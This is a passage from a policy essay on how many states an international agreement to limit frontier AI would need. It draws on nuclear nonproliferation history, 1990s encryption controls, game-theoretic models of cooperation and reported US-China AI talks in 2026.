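The group soon split over commercial interests. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium supply, while France, Germany, Switzerland and Belgium wanted to build fuel plants for foreign customers. Kennedy had described similar pressure in 1963, when Western allies wanted to lift some bans on selling strategic goods to communist countries. The nuclear suppliers neither met nor updated their own list for thirteen years. Verdier finds that countries joined the NPT at about half the usual rate between 1977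 and 1991. France and Germany returned to the group only after the Gulf War of 1991 exposed Iraq's nuclear programme, and the members then extended the controls to thousands of items.

Many states also had less need for a bomb because a superpower had promised to defend them. Norway gave up the option of building one when it joined NATO, the American-led alliance. Neighbouring Sweden, which was not then a member, kept a weapons programme until 1972.

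### Superpower collusion and separate deals

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers had to work together to force some states to comply. If only one of them had punished a state for seeking the bomb, it would have borne the full burden, and the other could have taken advantage by befriending that state. Even together, they had the means to punish only a few. They therefore needed most states to comply voluntarily, in return for the benefits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and some confidence that their rivals would comply too.

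To test this argument, Coe and Vaynman examined the negotiation of the NPT and compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the controls substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that the superpowers colluded because new nuclear states had caused trouble within each one's alliance, France in NATO and China in the communist bloc. Nuti gives more weight to the Soviet Union catching up with the United States in nuclear strength, which left each able to destroy the other. If he is right, the United States and China may find it harder to cooperate on AI while either still expects to win a decisive lead.

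Verdier asks why the superpowers combined a treaty open to all with separate deals for some states. In his model, a state that gives up the bomb while its rival builds one loses *z*, which is larger the more intense the rivalry. Building a bomb costs *c*. The superpowers offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. A state will join if:

a ≥ z − c − d

A member may still cheat. If *q* is the chance that it gets away with it and *s* is the penalty if it doesn't, the state will comply only if:

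a + s ≥ (z − c) ÷ (1 − q)

Suppose *z* − *c* is 6. If inspectors catch half of the cheats, the reward and penalty together must be worth at least 12. If inspectors catch only one in ten, they must be worth at least 60. When inspections are poor, an agreement's founders therefore have to offer larger rewards or threaten larger penalties.

A treaty gives every member the same terms, so its rewards have to be large enough for the most reluctant member. Separate deals can give each state only what it needs, but each one takes time and effort to negotiate. For example, suppose that ten states need rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and that negotiating any agreement costs 5:

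- One treaty for all ten costs 10 × 10 + 5 = 105.
- Ten separate deals cost 55 + 10 × 5 = 105.
- A treaty for the five cheapest states and separate deals for the others cost (5 × 5 + 5) + (40 + 5 × 5) = 95.

Combining a multilateral treaty with bilateral deals requires the fewest concessions from the superpowers. Some states may demand more for their restraint than it is worth to the superpowers, which then do better to leave those states out and penalise them. By this reasoning, Mexico and Morocco needed only the treaty, while South Korea and Ukraine needed extra persuasion. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty.

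Verdier tested the argument on the dates when up to 157 countries ratified the NPT. Countries in a long-running rivalry with another state joined at a rate 41% lower than similar countries without one. A superpower's security guarantee raised the rate by 71%. These results are tentative, because neither security threats nor guarantees had a statistically significant effect until Verdier allowed separately for members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. Verdier has no ready explanation for why those members were slow to join the NPT. Ratification is also an imperfect measure of restraint, since Iraq, Libya and North Korea all joined the treaty and then cheated.

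Both accounts depend on cooperation between the superpowers, which has since weakened. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that an arms race between the United States, China and Russia would undermine the wider controls.

### States that never wanted the bomb

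Perhaps few states have nuclear weapons simply because few wanted them. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016), a study of why states seek the bomb, opens with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." His public remark may have been misleading, because Brazil's navy was running a secret uranium enrichment programme at the time, and Verdier dates the start of the country's weapons programme to the same period.

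Other cases fit this explanation better. Verdier thinks that Bolivia, Senegal and several other early members would have agreed to forgo nuclear weapons for much less than the treaty offered them. About 160 of the world's roughly 190 states never seriously explored building a bomb, and many of them had neither a powerful enemy nor the money to build one.

But a state's interest in nuclear weapons can depend on what other states do. In 1963, Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons quickly and easily. He said it had no desire to do so, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Controls that restrained West Germany therefore also reduced Sweden's interest in a bomb. In *The End of Inhibition?* (2023), Anderson, Bell and Tretter credit American policy with helping to slow the spread of nuclear weapons,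 though they think it is becoming less effective.

Lack of interest probably explains why so few states tried to build nuclear weapons, while pressure and guarantees help explain why most of those that tried gave up. Lack of interest would do much less to support an agreement on AI, because almost all governments want software that can write code, design drugs and run public services, whereas few have a use for a nuclear bomb.

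### Why South Korea stopped and Pakistan and North Korea did not

South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. It arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The US government threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its remaining troops in the country. South Korea gave up the plant in 1976. The threat worked because South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and its nuclear energy plans. Hal Brands, in the forum introduced by Maddux, wonders how much the formal US guarantee to defend South Korea mattered compared with the troops who made it believable.

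Pakistan also ordered a French reprocessing plant, but France halted the deal in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan had another way to make a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a Dutch supplier to the European enrichment company Urenco. He returned home in 1975 with designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and a list of firms that made the parts. Pakistan's agents then bought many of these parts separately from Western companies, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group was too divided to tighten its controls.

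The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, but changed course after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, because it needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being." Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept up military aid until 1990. Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998 and now has about 170 warheads. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, until American and British investigators exposed it in 2003 and 2004.

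North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, partly to obtain Soviet reactors. But it also built its own reactor and mined its own uranium, so foreign suppliers had little to withhold. Verdier argues that North Korea stepped up its weapons programme when Soviet protection became less reliable in the late 1980s. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. An agreement with the United States froze production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

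Inspectors had discovered the problem fourteen years before that test, but other governments had no easy way to stop North Korea. Its artillery could reach Seoul, it had little trade to lose, and China did not want its government to collapse. The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* reports SIPRI's estimate that North Korea had 60 warheads in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier.

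Many states that might develop frontier AI are in a position like South Korea's in the 1970s, because they depend on American chips and, in some cases, on American protection. A state with enough chips already and few ties to the United States would be harder to stop. Pakistan's success also shows that one employee with the right designs can undo a successful restriction on equipment if the parts are for sale somewhere.

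### How AI compares with nuclear technology

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Amount needed | 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium, by the IAEA's planning figures | 160,000 H100s for 90 days to match Grok 4 in 2025, and fewer each year |
| Copying | Designs can be copied, but each bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the file can copy the whole model |
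| Civilian value | Power and medicine, mostly without weapons-grade material | The same model can serve both civilian and military users |
| Main developers | Governments | Private companies |
| Time to catch up | Usually many years | About four to seven months for published models |
| Detection | Explosions and radioactive traces, but small plants are hard to find | Large data centres are visible, but training leaves no comparable trace |

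Chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion. Few states can make either without foreign help, and a government can count both. But chips are ordinary commercial products sold in the millions, while civilian customers buy very little weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. An owner can also reuse chips for many training runs, whereas fissile material stays in the bomb.

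The amount of fissile material needed for a simple bomb changes slowly, because physics sets a minimum for any given design. Producing the material has become easier, since centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity of the older gaseous diffusion process and fit into smaller buildings. That improvement took decades, whereas better methods may cut the number of chips needed for AI to a third each year.

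Nuclear controls also had time to recover from their failures. Governments took about six years after the Gulf War to agree on stronger inspections. At that threefold rate, six years would reduce the number of chips needed to match Grok 4 to:

160,000 ÷ 3⁶ ≈ 220 H100s

If an AI agreement took six years to correct a mistake, a job that once required a giant data centre could by then fit into a single room. Its members would need to be able to revise the limits quickly, without a new treaty conference each time.

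A single failure to contain the technology is more serious with AI than with nuclear weapons, because an AI model can be copied. Khan's designs saved other states years of work, but those states still had to build thousands of centrifuges and enrich uranium, whereas someone who steals an AI model gets the finished product.

Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons designers generally want about 90%. An agreement can therefore allow nuclear power while restricting the material best suited to bombs. No similar threshold separates a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair from one that finds them for attackers to exploit. The NPT could also offer civilian technology as a reward for giving up weapons, whereas an AI agreement might have to restrict the technology its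 members want.

However, civilian uses can help a government that wants to back down. In *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Pauly (2021) argues that a state caught seeking a bomb is more likely to comply if it can deny that it ever meant to build one. Similarly, a government might find it easier to stop an oversized training run if it could blame a company's misunderstanding of the rules, though other states would then have less proof that it had meant to cheat.

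Private companies make that excuse more plausible, but they also make AI harder to control. Most nuclear weapons projects belonged to governments, which could classify the work and decide who joined. AI companies have customers abroad, compete for staff and sell access to their models. Imposing nuclear-style secrecy on them would have a high commercial cost, and a government would first need legal powers over companies that are used to running their own research.

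How easily other states can detect a project depends mainly on its size. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, 160,000 H100s would use more than 200 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city. The 320 H100s needed to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues would use less than half a megawatt. Iraq hid 7,000 people from inspectors for years, so satellites alone can't be relied on to find a building that small. A state can also use a powerful AI model in secret, whereas a nuclear weapon is a proven deterrent only once the state has shown that it has one, usually through a test.

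### Encryption controls in the 1990s

Until 1996, the US government classed most encryption software as a munition. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and officials feared that strong encryption would stop them from reading the messages of foreign governments and criminals. American companies could generally export mass-market encryption products only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter.

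A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez found one by trying values on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers for eight days. Web browsers sold inside the United States could use 128-bit keys. Trying every 128-bit key at the same speed would take 2⁸⁸ times as long as trying every 40-bit key, yet copying software with the longer keys cost almost nothing more.

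Strong encryption spread abroad anyway. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and others soon put copies on computers overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but never charged him. His supporters also printed the program's source code, because the export rules did not cover books. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a later version and rebuilt the software from it.

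Foreign programmers could also write strong encryption from published research. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and civil liberties groups challenged the controls in court as restrictions on free speech. In January 2000, the government lifted most limits on commercial encryption.

The controls had slowed the use of strong encryption, but partly by making ordinary users less secure. Some programs kept the weak export settings for years afterwards. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using these settings, even when both sides supported stronger encryption.

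An export law can do little to recover AI models once they are published, as with encryption software. Unpublished models are easier to protect than encryption was, because nobody can rebuild a frontier model from a textbook on an ordinary computer. It is therefore reasonable to restrict access to them for a time, even though the attempt to restrict encryption failed.

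## How to decide how many states an agreement needs

An agreement needs to include every state that could cross its threshold while the agreement is still needed, or supply another state that would. An agreement between the United States and China might be enough for a year. On the illustrative figures below, the best-equipped state outside the agreement would catch up with them about 14 months after they stopped, or after nearly two years if nobody sold it more chips. An agreement that has to last ten years needs far more members, or some way to hold back the states that stay out. Many of the models that economists and political scientists use to study how the number of parties affects an agreement treat states as interchangeable, but in AI a few states matter much more than the rest.

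### The membership test

The test is based on what a state could do, because its intentions can change while an agreement is in force. Sweden, for instance, told the United States in 1963 that its restraint on nuclear weapons depended on West Germany's. A state with the chips and researchers to cross the threshold therefore belongs on the list even if its government has no plans to do so, unless the members have some other way to stop it.

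An agreement may need to include some states as suppliers, even if they could never train a frontier model themselves. Taiwan and South Korea make chips and memory that a state outside the agreement would need, and China could have chips to spare by about 2030. A state also counts as a supplier if its companies might publish a model above the threshold.

How long the agreement has to last depends on its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that most proposals are for temporary limits, because broad limits also prevent people from getting the benefits of further development. The limits might end when companies have repaired the software that a new model could attack, or when researchers can show that a more capable system would stay under control. Nobody knows in advance how long such work will take, so negotiators should apply the test to a pessimistic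 end date as well as the expected one.

Finke's analysis assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, while some states with much less ability to develop frontier AI may stay out. The membership test gives a different list. Most of NATO's 32 members have too little compute to come near a high threshold, so their signatures would add little control. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which make chips, memory or chipmaking machines, are outside NATO, as are India and the Gulf states, which are buying chips in large numbers.

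### How soon an outsider could arrive

Suppose that the United States and China stop at training runs of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. The best-equipped outsider can manage 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is what 200,000 H100s could do in 90 days. It falls short by a factor of about 8.3. If its compute doubles each year and better methods cut the compute needed to a third, its effective capacity grows sixfold a year. The outsider arrives when this growth has closed the gap:

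years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth) = ln(8.3) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 1.2

If suppliers cut off a non-member's chips, only the methods improve. If they improve threefold each year, the non-member needs ln(8.3) ÷ ln(3), or about 1.9 years, to achieve the required 8.3-fold gain. If the members also stop their own research and methods then improve by a factor of only 1.5 a year, it needs about five years.

The table shows how many years it would take until the outsider could begin a 90-day run that matches the members' last one, for different values of yearly growth and the outsider's starting number of chips.

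| Yearly growth | Assumption | 200,000 H100s | 20,000 H100s | 2,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | No new chips, slow progress in methods | 5.2 | 10.9 | 16.6 |
| 3-fold | No new chips, threefold progress in methods | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 6-fold | Chips double, threefold progress in methods | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 12-fold | Chips double, sixfold progress in methods | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

If growth is sixfold a year, each extra 1.3 years that an agreement has to last means it must also cover states with a tenth as many chips. An agreement that has to last four years can't ignore a state with 2,000 H100s, which is less computing power than Nscale bought for its one site in Norway.

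Slowing an outsider's growth does more to delay it than starting with a bigger lead. If the outsider grows sixfold a year, a lead ten times as large adds only 1.3 years, whereas at 1.5-fold growth it adds nearly six. To hold off the best-equipped outsider for ten years, the members would have to keep its total growth below about 24% a year, which is far below the central estimates of progress in methods alone.

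The formula assumes that every run lasts 90 days, which makes the five-year result much too optimistic for the members. An outsider with no new chips and slowly improving methods could finish sooner by training for longer. Its 200,000 H100s could perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 750 days, or just over two years. If methods improved threefold a year, its fastest plan would be to wait nine months and then train for eleven, about 1.7 years in total. The members can rely on five years only if inspections, a lack of spare parts or something else prevents such long runs.

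Cooperation among outsiders would also shorten the delay. Three states with 200,000 H100s each could pool them and catch up in about seven months at sixfold growth. An outsider that stole or downloaded a suitable model would not have to wait. But the formula can also understate the delay, because it assumes that the outsider has enough skilled researchers, uses every chip for one run and needs no compute for experiments. Scher and colleagues expect the next developer to take a couple of years. That is reasonable given these opposing errors, but a careful government would also plan for less than a year.

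The calculation applies to keeping a fixed capability from outsiders. If the members only want to stay ahead, and they keep training at their limit with the latest methods, the outsider has to match the size of their runs to catch up. If its compute doubles yearly and its methods are as good as theirs, that takes ln(8.3) ÷ ln(2), or about three years.

### Why extra parties make cooperation harder

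Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives several reasons to hesitate before responding to these numbers by inviting every state. Reaching an agreement takes more time and information when more parties are involved. Going from two states to ten raises the number of pairs from one to 45. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, two governments had to find terms both could accept, whereas in 1914 it was hard even to establish which states mattered and what each wanted.

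A larger group is also more likely to include a state that cares little about the future, or one whose government is too weak to notice a breach and respond. If each member had a 5% chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10% with two members and 64% with twenty.

Punishment also becomes harder as more states join. When one of two states cheats, the other can retaliate against it alone. In a group of twenty, a member that retaliated by breaking the agreement would also harm the eighteen that had kept it, and they might then stop cooperating. This is a particular problem for AI, because a member that restarted a dangerous training run in response to a small breach would put everyone at risk.

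However, Oye identifies limits to working with fewer states. A small group usually gains less, and outsiders it harms may undermine it. Some tasks also require particular states. A trade deal can work with one partner, but an embargo on a critical technology can fail if a single supplier keeps selling. Chip controls are an embargo of this kind, so the group that runs them must include at least the supplier states.

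All this applies only if the governments prefer joint restraint to a race. If either the United States or China would rather race, then according to Oye's analysis the two have nothing to gain by cooperating, and changing the number of parties won't help.

Governments may also care less about their own gains than about whether a rival gains more. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that this concern seriously hinders cooperation between two states but usually matters less as the number of states grows. Suppose a deal benefits two states equally. If they are the only two, neither pulls ahead, so a government that cares only about its lead has no reason to sign. If there are ten equal states, both pull ahead of the other eight. Mosher (2003) replies in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that this reasoning rests on two inaccurate assumptions.

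The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem, because the United States and China are so far ahead of other states that neither would be much reassured by gaining relative to Canada or India. Adding other states to an agreement therefore does little to ease the rivalry, which the two governments have to deal with between themselves.

### Free riders and decisive states

A state outside an agreement may enjoy its benefits without sharing the cost. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes that agreements with no outside enforcer achieve little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains the difficulty with a model in which each country that cooperates pays a cost *c* and receives a benefit *d* for every country that cooperates, itself included. In the model's simplest version, a country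 that stays out receives the same benefits and pays nothing.

The members can deter a country from leaving by threatening to stop cooperating themselves. But the threat is credible only if the others would really be no worse off if they stopped. With *N* countries in the agreement, that requires:

d × (N − 1) − c ≤ 0, or N ≤ 1 + c ÷ d

Let *d* be 1 and *c* be 2.5. Three cooperating countries gain 0.5 each. If one leaves, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they stop, and the country that left gets nothing. Ten cooperating countries gain 7.5 each. If one leaves, the other nine still gain 6.5 each by continuing, while the one that left gains 9. An agreement can therefore hold among three countries but not among ten, although ten have much more to gain. Barrett finds that about 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small.

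This model doesn't fit AI well because it treats all countries as identical. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), most of the research that followed shares this assumption, so only the number of signatories matters. For an AI agreement, it is crucial which countries sign. China could defeat the agreement alone by continuing advanced AI development, and Taiwan could do so by supplying chips to a non-member, but the absence of fifty states with no large data centres might make no difference.

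Barrett also assumes that each extra participant adds the same amount to everyone's benefit. That assumption fits pollution better than dangerous AI models, because one defector who builds such a model could wipe out the whole benefit. The other members would then have much less reason to keep restraining themselves, so their threat to stop would be credible even in a large group. But carrying out the threat would bring back the race they had wanted to prevent.

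*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it believes the others will. In that case, rational governments would need little enforcement. The argument depends on governments believing that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it, because a government that expected to win safely would still be tempted to race.

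*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a two-player model to show that those beliefs also affect whether the leader joins at all. In a simplified version, an equal agreement is worth 1 to the leader, winning the race is worth 2, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. The leader has an 80% chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.96, so it joins. If it puts the chance at 20%, racing is worth 1.28, and the other state would have to offer concessions worth more than 0.28. A third party could help by providing some of these concessions, but adding one would not otherwise change the leader's choice.

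Free-riding is also easier to discourage when members control something outsiders want. Barrett points out that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that don't join, whereas the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable deterrent. Everyone would benefit from the safety an AI agreement provided, but its members could reserve chips and access to their models for states that joined.

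### Whether a larger agreement has to be weaker

Many states may be willing to join an agreement but accept only a weak limit. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue that large agreements tend to require more of their members if they start with a few committed states.

In one model, members vote on a single policy for the whole group. Suppose five states want training limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶, 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP. If all five decide by simple majority, the limit is the middle preference, 10²⁶. If the three strictest states start without the other two, the limit is 10²⁵. The smaller agreement is stricter, but it doesn't bind the two states that want the loosest limits.

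Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the conflict between breadth and depth comes from requiring all members to adopt the same policy. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols, by contrast, let countries emit different amounts. In one of Gilligan's examples, four states would each produce 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would produce 2. A treaty among the first four reduces the total from 6 units to about 3.5. Including the fifth reduces it to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts its own pollution by only a third, but the others cut theirs further in return.

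An AI agreement can use this flexibility only in part. A model capable of designing a pathogen is as dangerous in one country as in another, so a looser limit for a reluctant state would let it build what the agreement was meant to prevent. However, members could have different duties concerning exports, inspections and payments. For example, a state with no chip factories would not need to make commitments about chip output, and a poor state could pay less towards inspections.

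Gilligan also assumes that no treaty takes effect if any invited state refuses, and acknowledges that this is a limitation. The assumption matters because the fifth state in the example would do better outside a treaty that the other four kept. The United States and China would probably not give every invited state a veto over their agreement, and a reluctant state would know that.

The evidence from other fields is mixed. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that a single trade-off is too simple because depth has several dimensions. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect a conflict between breadth and depth when a large group of states makes its first trade agreement, but not in later ones. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a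 paper on the world trade system, raises the opposite possibility that, because the system works by consensus, a conflict absent at first could appear as membership grows.

*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* uses a model to show that a small group of members can grow over time. In the model, states choose between a narrow, deep agreement that lasts and a broad, shallow one that doesn't. This research gives the United States and China some reason to set the limit before inviting others and to require new members to accept it unchanged, but no reason to exclude a state that could cross the threshold.

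### One treaty or separate deals

Once the members know whom they need, they have to decide whether to offer everyone the same terms. In Verdier's account of nuclear weapons agreements, a single treaty gives willing states more than they need to join, while separate deals take more work to negotiate. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* (Thompson and Verdier, 2014) applies this trade-off to other kinds of agreement.

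Thompson and Verdier predict a single treaty when negotiation and monitoring are expensive and states want similar rewards, or when the activity does little harm abroad. Human rights agreements fit the second condition, because abuses at home usually do little harm to other countries. Separate deals are common in foreign investment, where states have very different interests, governments can start from a standard text, and investors notice breaches themselves. Where negotiation and monitoring are expensive and states' interests also differ widely, as in trade and climate policy, Thompson and Verdier expect agreements to mix general and individual terms and to exclude the most states.

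Private information favours a single treaty. In the earlier example, ten states needed rewards of 1 to 10 and each negotiation cost 5, so one treaty and ten separate deals both cost 105. If the founders can't tell which states would settle for less, all ten will claim to need 10. Separate deals would then cost 10 × 10 + 10 × 5 = 150, while the treaty would still cost 105.

AI probably belongs in the same category as trade and climate policy, because compliance is hard to monitor, many companies and government agencies have a stake, and one country's development can endanger others. States would also give up very different amounts by agreeing to restraint. France would have to restrain Mistral, while many states have no developer near the threshold. Under the model, these conditions suggest a common limit with separate deals for the states that are hardest to persuade.

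Thompson and Verdier's prediction about exclusion is less useful for AI, because they assume that the founder values every member's compliance equally and can leave out those that demand too much. A state may demand a lot because it has the chips, factories or researchers to defeat the agreement, so the founders may have to meet its demands. They can safely exclude only states that could neither cross the threshold in time nor supply another state that would.

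The model also assumes that signatories keep their promises and that the other states don't bargain together. Both assumptions may fail for an AI agreement. Members could cheat in secret, and middle-sized states that depend on American chips would have good reason to negotiate as a group. The model also has a single founder, whereas China and the United States would have to agree on what to offer those states.

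### Matching the finding to the form

| Finding | Result of the membership test | Form that fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable states and durable chip control | No outsider arrives in time if suppliers withhold chips | Bilateral agreement, backed by the supplier states | A supplier starts selling |
| Few capable states and fast diffusion | An outsider arrives before the purpose is served, even without new chips | Bilateral agreement to begin with, a supplier group at once, and a treaty that other capable states join before they arrive | The membership grows too slowly |
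| Many capable states | Several outsiders can already cross the threshold | Global treaty, with separate deals for states that demand more | A decisive state stays out |

Any of these rows could apply today, depending on the limit and how long the agreement has to last. At a limit of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, on current evidence, the first row applies if the agreement's purpose takes a year to achieve, and the second if it takes five. Two dozen or more states can probably already exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so at that limit the third row applies from the start.

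Negotiators should draw up one list of states for the agreement's first year and another for its last, because the agreement has to work until it ends. Both lists should include states that supply frontier developers, even if those states are not close to the frontier themselves. A common error is to count only the current leaders, which gives a membership of two in December 2026.

One form of agreement can lead to another, so it is also an error to treat them as exclusive. Scher and colleagues want few parties at first so that the agreement can respond quickly, but they expect its council to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that adoption by leading states such as the United States and China could give others a powerful incentive to sign.

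Outsiders keep advancing while the members negotiate, so the timing of each step matters. In the sixfold case above, cutting off the best-equipped outsider's chips on the first day delays its arrival to 1.9 years. If the cutoff comes after six months, the outsider arrives at 1.6 years. If it comes after a year, the outsider arrives at 1.3 years, barely later than if the members had done nothing. The United States and China would therefore need to bring in the supplier states before their own agreement took effect.

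## What the United States and China can settle between themselves

The United States and China could agree to warn each other of AI accidents, keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and compare how they test new models. Each of these promises would be useful whatever other states did. A cap or pause on training would be much less secure, because a third state could eventually build what the two had given up. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but they had not agreed to limit AI development.

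### Talks from 2023 to September 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, as Li Yan (2026) recalls in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026) describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The understanding applies to one decision that each government already controls, and it does not limit the AI systems that either can build.

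The Geneva talks lapsed after Trump replaced Biden. Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026, but a month later only the Chinese government had announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of the American side. The weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September, he concentrated on setting up a channel for AI incidents.

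Both governments published the results of the Washington summit. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), its terms include a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. CCTV News published the Chinese text, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), which lists eight points. The seventh contains the same two commitments and sets the next round for November. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

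The American and Chinese texts use different names for the technology. The White House says the two sides agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording". The Chinese text still uses "artificial intelligence". The difference has had no practical effect so far, but it shows that the White House can describe something as agreed when the Chinese government has only declined to object. That is a reason for caution about later American accounts that can't be checked against a Chinese text.

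Trump played down the talks. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he told reporters that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject, that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that the United States would stay ahead.

### The Shenzhen meeting and the "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account doesn't mention the incident channel, military decisions or any joint rules.

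The American accounts go further. On the day of the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some limits, at least a minimum, would be good. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The next day he told reporters at the White House that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

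Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the same day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first rule would require a person to approve every shot by an automated gun that defends a ship against missiles, while the second would apply only to large operations. Bessent didn't say which operations count as major.

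No written statement released after the talks mentions the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. Xi's public call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account but much more general, so for now the main evidence for the agreement is what one American official said in an interview.

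| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | On risks and benefits, next meeting by November | On risks and benefits, next round in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides will use "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording |
| Joint limits (November) | Trump announced "joint guardrails" | Xi called for coordination on safety risks |
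| Military decisions (November) | Bessent reported agreement on human involvement | Nothing beyond a general call for human control |

On 3 December, American officials met six firms that had signed a White House accord on AI. The firms agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The United States and China appear to have reached no new agreement by the time of that meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

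None of these agreements restricts the size of a training run, the number of chips a developer may use or the models it may release. Neither government has published a definition of an incident or named the officials who would answer a call. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. The texts also contain no means of verification, which matters little for an exchange of views but would be important for a limit on training.

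### Reasons to begin with two

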